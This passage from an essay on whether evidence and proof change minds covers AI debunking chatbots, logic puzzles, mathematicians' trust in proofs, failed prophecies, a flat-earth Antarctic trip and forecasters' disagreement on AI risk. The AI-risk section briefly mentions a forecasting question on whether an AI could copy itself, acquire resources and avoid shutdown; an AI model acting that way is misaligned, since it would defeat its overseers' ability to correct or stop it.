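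The experiments therefore support a weaker version of the direction claim than the debunking results alone suggest. People move towards the conclusion favoured by what *looks* like evidence to them. In the strict sense, an invented laboratory report is not evidence, because its author would have produced it whether or not the theory was true. But a person who doesn't know the report is invented can't treat it differently from a real one, and a perfect Bayesian with the same trust in the source would make the same mistake. Alexander's policy of trusting the professors would have stopped participants in these experiments from being persuaded by the false arguments, but also by some of the true ones.

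Participants were more cautious about what they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, they wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised it by no more than 9 points with any of the models, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. People may want stronger grounds for endorsing a claim publicly than for privately thinking that it could be true.

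### Who took part, and what they learned

Nearly all of these participants were Americans who take online surveys for money. They did not know in advance that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, but they had already agreed to take part in a study. People like Hampden, who declined to look through the telescope, might never start the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested people who go to conspiracy theorists' meetings or organise their lives around a theory.

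Costello's team also put the debunking AI on a public website. Dollman (2025) found in *Debunkbot Analysis* that 61% of the visitors whose results he analysed became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common response was to be 100% certain both before and after. These visitors were far more educated and more Democratic than the American public, some were clearly joking, and about a third of those who finished had refused to let researchers use their data. There was also no control group, so the 17% are weak evidence that the conversation backfired for anyone. The figures do show that people's responses can vary widely even when the average moves in one direction.

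All the main results rely on people's ratings of their own belief. Participants might lower their ratings out of politeness or because they have guessed what the researchers want, which is a problem for all surveys. The 2024 study's two-month follow-up makes politeness a less likely explanation, since people had little reason to still be polite to a chatbot they had used once. But both 2026 papers measured belief on the same day, so they can't show how long a false belief would last if nobody corrected it, or whether the effect of a single message lasts as long as that of a full conversation.

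Correcting one false belief may not make a person better at spotting the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items without help. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the AI. But their accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

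That doesn't prove that the AI made them worse, because everyone in the study used it. People who judged headlines alone might also have grown tired or careless. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the AI that day, did not fall significantly. But it did not improve either, although the AI had repeatedly explained the right answers. They had accepted its conclusions about particular pictures without learning to judge pictures on their own.

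## How people respond to proofs in logic and mathematics

People who talked to the debunking AI had to take its facts on trust. A proof requires much less trust, because anyone who accepts the premises can check each step. Proofs are therefore the hardest test of the claim that a person who understands a proof accepts its conclusion. If people reject a short proof, a defender of the claim cannot explain the rejection by saying they lacked facts.

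### The Monty Hall problem

In a game show, a prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Most people think switching makes no difference, since the prize could be behind either unopened door.

In fact, a contestant who switches wins two times in three. Suppose she picks door 1:

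| Where the prize is | Door the host opens | If she stays | If she switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 2 or 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | 2 | Loses | Wins |

The three rows are equally likely, and switching wins in two of them. The same reasoning applies whichever door she picks first.

When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave this answer in *Parade* magazine, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding it. According to Levy, some came from people with doctorates in mathematics. But the letters are weak evidence against the proof claim. Nobody checked whether the writers had followed a proof before rejecting the answer, and readers who agreed with vos Savant had less reason to write.

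Some writers may also have imagined a different game, in which the host opens one of the other two doors at random and it happens to be empty. Staying and switching are then equally good. The contestant's own door hides the prize in a third of all games, and in those the host always opens an empty door. In half of the other games, he reveals the prize by accident and she never gets to choose. Her own door therefore hides the prize in half of the games that remain. So a person can reject the answer because she has different premises in mind, without making a mistake in the proof.

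Levy thinks the critics should have deferred to vos Savant. That is easier to say in hindsight, because mathematicians normally have good reason to trust their own training over a magazine column.

He could have tested vos Savant's answer without following the proof. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that switching wins two times in three and a 90% chance that it wins half the time. He plays 60 games, switches every time and wins 40. That result is about 30 times as likely if vos Savant is right, so his confidence in her answer should rise to 77%, whereas following the table would make him certain at once. He might also find the proof easier to follow with 100 doors, where the host opens 98 empty ones and the contestant's first choice is right only once in 100 games.

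### The Wason task and "truth wins"

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another famous puzzle, the selection task, in the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number, but a vowel behind the 7 would break it.

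Only 10% to 20% of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, on their own. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*). In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Most, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

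Psychologists, notably Patrick Laughlin, call the usual pattern "truth wins". If one member of a group has understood the problem, the group ends up adopting her answer, even if she was the only one defending it. Laughlin and Ellis set out conditions for this in 1986:

- The problem has an answer that someone can demonstrate within a system of words or mathematics.
- The members who are wrong know enough to recognise a correct solution when another member proposes it.
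- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to them.

"Truth wins" may not fully explain the results for the Wason task. If 10% to 20% of people can solve it alone, a group of five has a 41% to 67% chance of including someone who can. The groups did somewhat better than that, which suggests that some groups worked out the answer together.

### Do arguments persuade people, or does confidence?

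A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds the most certain. To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave people short written arguments that didn't show how confident the writer had been. In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

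In one logic puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. People are asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

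Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle, 39% switched to the right one after reading a single argument for it, and nearly all of those who switched could then explain why it was right. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with arguments picked at random from those earlier participants had written, 49% switched to the right answer.

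People were not just responding to persuasive wording. In another version, the researchers asked whether a married person was looking at a *married* person, which does depend on whether Linda is married. They showed participants the same argument for "yes", though it was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted it.

In the first version, 35% of those who got the answer wrong chose the top of the confidence scale, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about", but the more confident half were as likely to change their minds as the rest. In the experiments on capital punishment and gun control, by contrast, people with strong views found fault with opposing arguments. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument about Linda is so simple that some people see the point before they begin to think of objections.

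Face-to-face discussion worked better than a written argument. Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% gave the right answer after talking in groups. All 11 groups in which at least one student had understood the puzzle beforehand adopted the right answer. In five of them a single student persuaded everyone else, and in four the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups found the right answer although every member had started with the same wrong one.

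The researchers left one other group out of these figures. One of its members had solved the puzzle, but the group decided that "married" and "not married" do not cover everybody, since there are also widowers and people in civil unions. The objection is not very strong, because a widower is not married. But the group was disputing a premise, and a person can do that even if they understand the proof perfectly.

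The students then tried to apply the reasoning to two new puzzles, one with the same structure and one where there really was no way to tell the answer. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer to the first puzzle, 31 solved both. The other 24 had accepted the conclusion without understanding the reasoning well enough to use it again, and some may have just gone along with the group.

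Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### When truth loses

Even in arithmetic, groups do not always adopt the correct answer when one member has found it. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many children said €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups with a member who had solved this problem adopted the correct answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. Groups working on the stamp problem often went along with a confident child who had the wrong answer.

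The children who were right could do the sum, but they may have found it hard to explain why the wrong answer was wrong. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, they may have lacked the ability to demonstrate the right answer. When the collector pays €80 for a stamp he has just sold for €70, he seems to lose €10, which appears to cancel his first profit. The illusion depends on the stamp being the same one. In another study, when undergraduates heard about two different objects instead of one, the share giving the wrong answer fell from 46% to 12%.

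Other researchers have found a larger role for confidence. Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

The puzzle experiments are the best evidence that demonstration can bring people to agree. Sound arguments changed many people's minds within minutes, including those of very confident people, while unsound arguments changed almost none. But more than half of the people who read a single sound argument about Linda kept their wrong answer, so showing someone a proof is not always enough to convince them. Nobody tested whether these people had understood the argument, so the result doesn't refute the claim that people who understand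 a proof accept its conclusion. The puzzles also had nothing to do with anyone's religion, politics or income, so the results may not carry over to proofs of unwelcome conclusions.

### Students who accept a proof and still want to check

Some people accept a proof but still want to test its conclusion. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, describes a 1982 study in which Fischbein showed high school students a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One way to prove this is to rewrite n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so their product is a multiple of 6. Many students agreed that the proof was valid but wanted to try a large number to be sure.

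If a student were certain that a proof was sound, testing the result on a large number would tell her nothing new. But if she thinks there is a 5% chance that she missed a mistake, checking is sensible. Other students misunderstood what a proof is. Chazan found that some thought a geometrical proof applied only to the diagram on the page. These students are not counterexamples to the claim that people who understand a proof accept its conclusion, because they did not understand the proof.

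Hume noticed in 1739 that even experts doubt their own proofs. He wrote that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over a proof, "but still more by the approbation of his friends". These doubts are reasonable when a proof is long. If a reader has an independent 99.9% chance of judging each step of a 1,000-step proof correctly, she has only a 37% chance of judging every step correctly.

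### How mathematicians become convinced

Mathematicians often accept theorems without checking the proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, has a proof that would run to more than 10,000 pages. Most mathematicians accept the result, but few have read a complete proof. Michael Aschbacher, who worked on the proof, considers the theorem proven, although he is sure that the proof contains errors nobody has found.

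In Weber and Mejia-Ramos's survey of 118 research mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because an academic journal had published it, and 83% agreed that they were often very confident in a proof because they trusted its author. But one mathematician said in an interview that if she could not follow a proof, she would be "psychologically disabled" from using the result, even if someone she respected immensely believed it.

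An author's name seems to matter most when readers cannot settle the question by checking. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 mathematicians to rate an argument that was persuasive but not a strict proof. Those who knew it came from a textbook by the eminent mathematician J. E. Littlewood rated it 17 points higher out of 100 than those who did not. The author's name made no difference when the researchers used actual proofs, which were fairly simple. This supports the proof claim for short proofs, since expert readers responded to the reasoning itself.

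Mathematicians also learn from examples, and they can tell strong examples from weak ones. Weber asked 97 of them to judge evidence that a certain sequence contained no perfect squares. One group read that a computer had checked the first 10,000 terms and found no squares, and rated this evidence 16 out of 100 for persuasiveness on average. The other group read that the remainders of these terms after division by 4 alternated between 2 and 3. Squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1, so none of the terms could be a square. This group gave an average rating of 44.

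Likelihood ratios can explain the difference. Most large numbers aren't squares, so a computer could easily check 10,000 terms without finding one even if the sequence contained a square further on. But a pattern is very unlikely to continue for 10,000 terms by chance. Mathematicians have good reason to be wary of the weaker kind of evidence. For example, 1141n² + 1 is not a perfect square for any whole number n from 1 to 10²⁵, but it is for some larger values. Even so, 27% of the mathematicians in Weber's study said that a large number of examples had at some point convinced them of a claim in their own work.

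Mathematicians also use examples when checking proofs. When Weber watched eight mathematicians judge whether proofs were correct, they were unsure about a step on 77 occasions. They proved the step in full on 15 of these, sketched an argument for it on 33 and tried examples on 19. They often tried only a few examples, or just one.

### Disagreement about a short proof

Mathematicians disagree about some short proofs, so their disagreements cannot all be due to the difficulty of checking very long ones. Weber and colleagues report that 109 mathematicians disagreed with one another about a short proof of a standard result in calculus, that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant. The proof swapped the order of taking a limit and integrating, which is not always allowed. The swap was allowed in this case, but the proof did not include a justification.

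Of these mathematicians, 27% called the proof valid and 73% called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians thought it was valid, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. When the researchers pointed out the missing explanation, more than 80% of those on each side agreed that this was a reasonable criticism. But 24 of the 29 who had called the proof valid said that it did not make the proof invalid.

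These experts understood the same few lines, and most agreed about what was missing, but they disagreed about whether the argument was a proof. This counts against the uniformity claim even in mathematics, but not against the proof claim, because they disagreed about how much a proof has to spell out, not about the integral of 1/x. Such disputes may be uncommon. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid, and concluded that disagreement was mainly about unusual methods, such as drawing a conclusion from a picture.

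Experts may also be unable to tell whether a long argument is a proof. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a major problem about how addition and multiplication are related. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023), his proof was more than 500 pages long and relied on new definitions and theories that almost no mathematicians could understand. Even if the proof had been correct, it would not have met the conditions for truth to win, because his colleagues could not have recognised that it was correct.

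### Proofs that a computer has checked

A computer can check every step of a proof, but someone still has to make sure that it has proved the right thing. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Five outside experts, including Arthur Jaffe, who had earlier set out the problem with Edward Witten, checked the proof privately, then accepted and released it in November. As Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the computer had settled whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the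 definitions it is given. If someone defined "prime" as "odd" by mistake, Lean would certify that 9 is prime. Douglas and colleagues therefore compared OpenAI's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem was initially a little too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

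The committee's work gave other people a reason to believe the theorem without having to understand the proof. A Lean certificate alone may be enough for some experts. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes a researcher's response to an OpenAI proof that solved one of his favourite problems, which he had left open in 2016. When a colleague sent him the proof, he was too busy to look at it, but he presumed it was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

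Mathematicians want more from a proof than a reason to believe the theorem. In the survey of 118 mathematicians, 74% said they sometimes read a published proof to improve their understanding, without checking whether it was correct. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that a proof can be formally correct and still lack epistemic value, meaning value as a source of knowledge or understanding. If they are right, a certificate can give mathematicians good reason to accept a theorem but leave them much of the work of understanding it.

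## Observations outside the laboratory

People lose almost nothing by changing their answer to a laboratory puzzle, but Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, lost his job in December 1954 for spreading a prophecy that he expected to come true within days. Cases like his involve real evidence and high stakes, but researchers can't control what evidence people encounter or know what they would have believed without it.

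### The flood that never came

The prophecy came from Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers to rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and described what followed in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

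According to the book, neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, and early that morning Martin announced a new message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers, who had turned most reporters away, now contacted the newspapers themselves. The psychologists concluded that people who are deeply committed to a belief, and have fellow believers around them, may respond to its refutation by holding it more firmly and trying harder to convert others. "Show him facts or figures and he questions your sources," they wrote of such a man in the book's opening lines, which the blog post *A man with a conviction is a hard man to change* (2016) reproduces. Festinger explained this response as a result of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which new converts help to relieve.

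*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the account's main claims are false. Thomas Kelly, a political scientist by training and not the philosopher of the same name quoted earlier, read the researchers' notes in a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. If the account is right, it is a striking counterexample to the direction claim, because the lack of a flood on 21 December is about as strong as evidence against a prediction of a flood on that date can be.

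The case supports the theory only if the group hardly recruited before the prophecy failed and recruited eagerly afterwards. Kelly found that Martin's group had been recruiting for months. In August Laughead sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September. The psychologists also described similar events in different ways. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists counted this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they used this as an example of how hard the group was trying to win converts.

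The recruiting did not last either. An observer who visited on Christmas Day noted that he saw no leadership or recruitment. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group dissolved. Martin went on to teach for decades as Sister Thedra, but the 24 volumes of her teachings compiled by later followers contain no defense of the prediction or the message that cancelled it.

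The researchers also supplied some of the evidence the believers responded to. One paid observer, Elizabeth Williams, told the group that she had dreamed of a shining man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation. Riecken became "Brother Henry", whom Martin called the favourite son of God. On the night the saucers were due, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why they hadn't come, then walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. "I've cut every bridge," Laughead told him. "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and said that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message that called off the flood.

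Laughead's words sound like pure motivated reasoning, but he was trying to reassure a friend who had asked for reassurance. We can't know what he or Martin would have concluded without the observers, who made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

Kelly's evidence is stronger on what the group did than on what its members believed. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children, so all three had reasons to stop talking about the flood whether or not they still believed in the message. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted. Charles Laughead later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which is closer to reinterpreting the prophecy than to abandoning it. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should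 have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed.

Kelly anticipates this objection and replies that belief in alien messages was common in their circle and didn't depend on Martin. This seems right, and it makes their behaviour easier to understand. A dry day on 21 December refutes the claim that a flood would come then. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Martin received messages from space, since she might have misread one, and it is very little evidence about whether aliens exist. A reasonable person who began with all three beliefs would lose the first and might keep the third. The three of them seem to have done roughly that, but they also went on studying psychic messages, in which a reasonable person would have lost a good deal of confidence.

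Other groups have mostly not behaved as the book predicts. Hardyck and Braden reported in 1962 that a Pentecostal group largely kept its beliefs after its prophecy failed, but did not try harder to win converts. A Baha'i sect that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed their recruiting. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) found that the most common outcome in the published cases was the end of the group. He argues that survivorship bias had misled some scholars of religion into concluding that such groups usually survive, because surviving sects are easier to study than vanished ones. Groups that had based their predictions on an accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on one person's revelations. This is expected if members were responding to evidence,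 because a failed date discredits a psychic more than it discredits the Bible. But a group can also collapse for other reasons, such as its members' embarrassment or its leader's departure.

The validity of cognitive dissonance theory doesn't depend on what happened in Martin's group. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who work on the theory, point out in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that thousands of experiments have tested it since, and that Festinger and his colleagues never predicted that belief would always intensify or stay intense forever. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who thought the article was genuine later expressed a stronger belief in his divinity. But the participants decided for themselves whether to believe the article, so those who did may have differed from the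 rest in other ways.

### The midnight sun

Will Duffy, a pastor from Denver, spent three years arranging a test much like the one on the Bedford Canal. Near the South Pole the sun doesn't set in December, because the earth's tilt keeps that end turned towards it all day. Most flat-earthers denied this. Their usual map puts the North Pole at the centre of a disc and Antarctica around the rim, so a sun circling above the disc would spend part of each day far away on the opposite side. Duffy promised to concede that the earth was flat if the sun set.

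He invited 48 online video makers from both sides, according to *The Final Experiment (expedition)*. Four flat-earthers and four of their opponents went to Union Glacier in Antarctica in December 2024, IFLScience reported, and they filmed the sun continuously as it circled the sky without setting.

Jeran Campanella, one of the best-known flat-earthers there, admitted his mistake on camera. "I thought that there was no 24-hour Sun," he said, according to ScienceAlert, and added that he had been pretty sure of it. He did not say at the time that the earth was round. Nightingale, in the Post Millennial, quotes him as accepting that the sun circles the sky in the south and telling viewers to work out for themselves what that means. Some of the others also stopped denying the midnight sun. ExplorersWeb's *Flat Earthers Puzzled by Observable Evidence That the Earth Is Not Flat* described at least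 one participant as cautiously shaken and others as holding to their beliefs.

It may look absurd to accept the midnight sun and still doubt the globe, but Bayes' rule allows it. Suppose a man is 95% sure that the earth is flat. If it is flat, he thinks there is a 90% chance that the usual map is right and a 10% chance that some other arrangement would let the sun circle Antarctica. He is therefore about 86% sure that there is no midnight sun. When he sees it, the likelihood ratio in favour of a globe is 10, and his credence in a flat earth should fall from 95% to 66%. He has lost the bet and should be much less confident, but he should still think that the earth is probably flat. (The trouble lies in his prior, since he has ignored or explained away a great deal of earlier evidence.)

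The people who stayed at home relied on video and the travellers' accounts. Reports of how they responded are poor. FunFactz, a trivia website whose count of the people on the trip differs from those in other sources, quotes Duffy as saying that the flat-earth community was "imploding" and that its members had "all come up with their own conspiracies". It also reports that Campanella now tries to persuade flat-earthers that they are wrong, and that former friends have attacked him publicly. Duffy is not a neutral witness, and nobody surveyed Campanella's audience before and after the trip.

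Campanella's admission ought to be stronger evidence to other flat-earthers than anything a scientist says, because he was a prominent flat-earther with strong reasons not to make it. But a viewer who is nearly certain that the earth is flat may conclude that he has sold out, just as the bank customer who was sure of trouble lost faith in the spokesman. The travellers may also have been unusually open to persuasion. Most of those invited didn't go, and those who did were willing to fly to a place where they could be proved wrong, whereas Hampden wouldn't even look through the telescope.

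### Does science advance by funerals?

The physicist Max Planck doubted that scientists respond to evidence better than most people, as they are supposed to. He wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents "eventually die" and a younger generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced.

Direct tests have given little support to Max Planck's claim that new scientific ideas prevail because their opponents die, not because they are persuaded. Hull, Tessner and Diamond found in 1978 that age made only a small difference to how readily scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Among geologists, older researchers accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

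The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took the remark about funerals more literally. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They then compared the narrow fields in which these people had worked with similar fields whose stars had lived, before and after each death. The main results concern how many papers other researchers published:

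| Papers in the dead scientist's field | Change relative to similar fields |
|---|---|
| By former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |

The new papers mostly came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's old rivals. These papers dealt with the field's central topics but drew on more recent research and on ideas from other fields. The stars do not seem to have kept these people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. The effect was largest where the star had been most eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge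 such a person.

This is good evidence that eminent scientists influence what others work on, but it doesn't show that they refused to believe anything, because the researchers counted papers and grants, not opinions. An outsider might have been convinced for years that the star was wrong but judged that another field offered a better career. The newcomers also didn't usually overturn what the field believed. That finding rests on an index of how often later papers cite a new work without also citing the work it built on, and *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) disputes that this kind of index measures innovation.

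Research on citations comes a little closer to Planck's claim. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Shared Leadership in Scientific Teams* (2023) describes work by Cui and colleagues, who followed individual careers and found that scientists cited older papers as they aged and that senior researchers challenged new ideas. But most new ideas in science turn out to be wrong, and senior researchers may criticise more of them because they have seen similar ones fail.

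### Psychologists who stated their beliefs in advance

In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues examined whether scientists change their minds in response to new evidence. They asked psychologists to estimate the true size of the effects found in well-known psychology experiments, first before four large projects repeated those experiments and again once the results were out.

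The psychologists shifted their beliefs towards the replication results by about as much as they had predicted, but by less than they should have under a Bayesian model if they trusted the replications. Suppose a psychologist thinks that a technique raises test scores by 4 points, and a large replication with a margin of error a quarter as wide as her own finds no effect. An estimate's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its margin of error, so the replication deserves 16 times the weight of her prior opinion, and her estimate should fall to about 0.2 points. If it falls only to 2, she has underinferred, as most people do in experiments where they draw chips from bags.

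The condition about trust matters because a psychologist who suspects that the replicators ran the experiment badly should move less. That suspicion could be a convenient excuse, but McDiarmid and colleagues found no sign that people became more critical of a replication when criticism would have protected their existing opinion, or that those with a personal investment in an effect moved less. The students, by contrast, found fault with unwelcome studies of the death penalty. Psychologists who had agreed to put their predictions on record may have been more open-minded than their colleagues, and they may have wanted to match those predictions. The study supports the direction claim among experts judging evidence in their own subject, where being wrong can be embarrassing.

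### Believing a result and acting on it

Officials who decide how to spend public money have more power than psychologists to act on research results, and more reason to hope for a particular result. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, aid workers and researchers at workshops on evaluating development programmes. They asked participants how effective they expected a programme to be, showed them results, and asked again.

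Participants responded more to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was. A gain of 5 points, give or take 1, is much stronger evidence than a gain of 5 points, give or take 10, but people tended to treat such results too similarly. Together, the two errors favour programmes with erratic results, because an occasional large success raises expectations more than the failures lower them.

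The optimism might come from wanting aid to work, since many of these people had made it their career. It is hard to be sure, because laboratory experiments on good and bad news have given conflicting results even when researchers could control what people wanted. No motive is needed to explain the neglect of precision, which resembles the way people treated weak and strong playing cards too much alike.

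An official can also accept a result and still not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a specialist team. The trials tested small changes to how a city communicates with residents, such as a clearer letter. The cities had chosen to run the trials and had results for their own residents, so they could not object that the evidence came from somewhere else. They adopted the new version in only 27% of cases.

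The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes the cities adopted, though it should have mattered much more if disbelief were the main obstacle. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. Cities kept the change in 67% of those cases, compared with 12% where the trial had introduced a new communication. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore blamed organisational inertia, since an improved version of an existing letter goes out again the next year unless someone changes it back, whereas someone has to find the time and money to send a new one.

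The study did not measure what officials believed, so disbelief may have played some part. If city officials neglect precision, as the workshop participants did, weak and strong results might have convinced them equally. But doubt about the evidence can't easily explain why the same cities were over five times as likely to keep a change to an existing letter as to keep sending a new one. Someone who looked only at what the cities did would have wrongly blamed disbelief for an administrative problem.

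### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In the cases so far, one side could point to a result. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction. The institute chose a question on which nobody could point to a result, which was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

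Twenty-two people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI took part in the study. The 11 who were worried were all specialists in AI or in risks to humanity. Most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

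Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the median forecast was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would require evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

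Believers in conspiracy theories had changed their views much more after eight minutes with a chatbot. But the chatbot could tell them facts they didn't know, whereas these participants soon knew most of each other's arguments and were disagreeing about events decades away. They also knew each other's forecasts and still disagreed, so by Aumann's theorem they could not all have been ideal reasoners with a shared prior and common knowledge of one another's opinions.

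Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. They found little sign that people had failed to engage or had misunderstood the other side. The groups' expectations for the next few years also differed too little to account for it. The groups disagreed more about the long run, such as how quickly AI would surpass people and whether society would have time to adapt. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a large fall in population, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

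The researchers also suspected a deeper difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of doom usually fail, so they wanted strong evidence before accepting another. The worried participants thought humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, and saw no reason to expect that to last once something more intelligent existed. These are differences in priors, and a few weeks of discussion provides little evidence about which starting point is better. Motive could have contributed too, since some of the specialists had built careers on the danger and the superforecasters had reputations for resisting alarm. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't separate these causes.

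The forecasts record what 22 people thought in 2023, before much of the progress in AI since then. The closest follow-up is of a larger tournament the institute held in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists also disagreed about AI. When the institute checked the short-term predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025. Across the questions that had been settled, though, people who were more worried about the long run were not clearly more accurate than those who were less worried, so the results gave neither side much reason to defer to the other.

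## Surveys and clinical reports: are stated beliefs held as beliefs?

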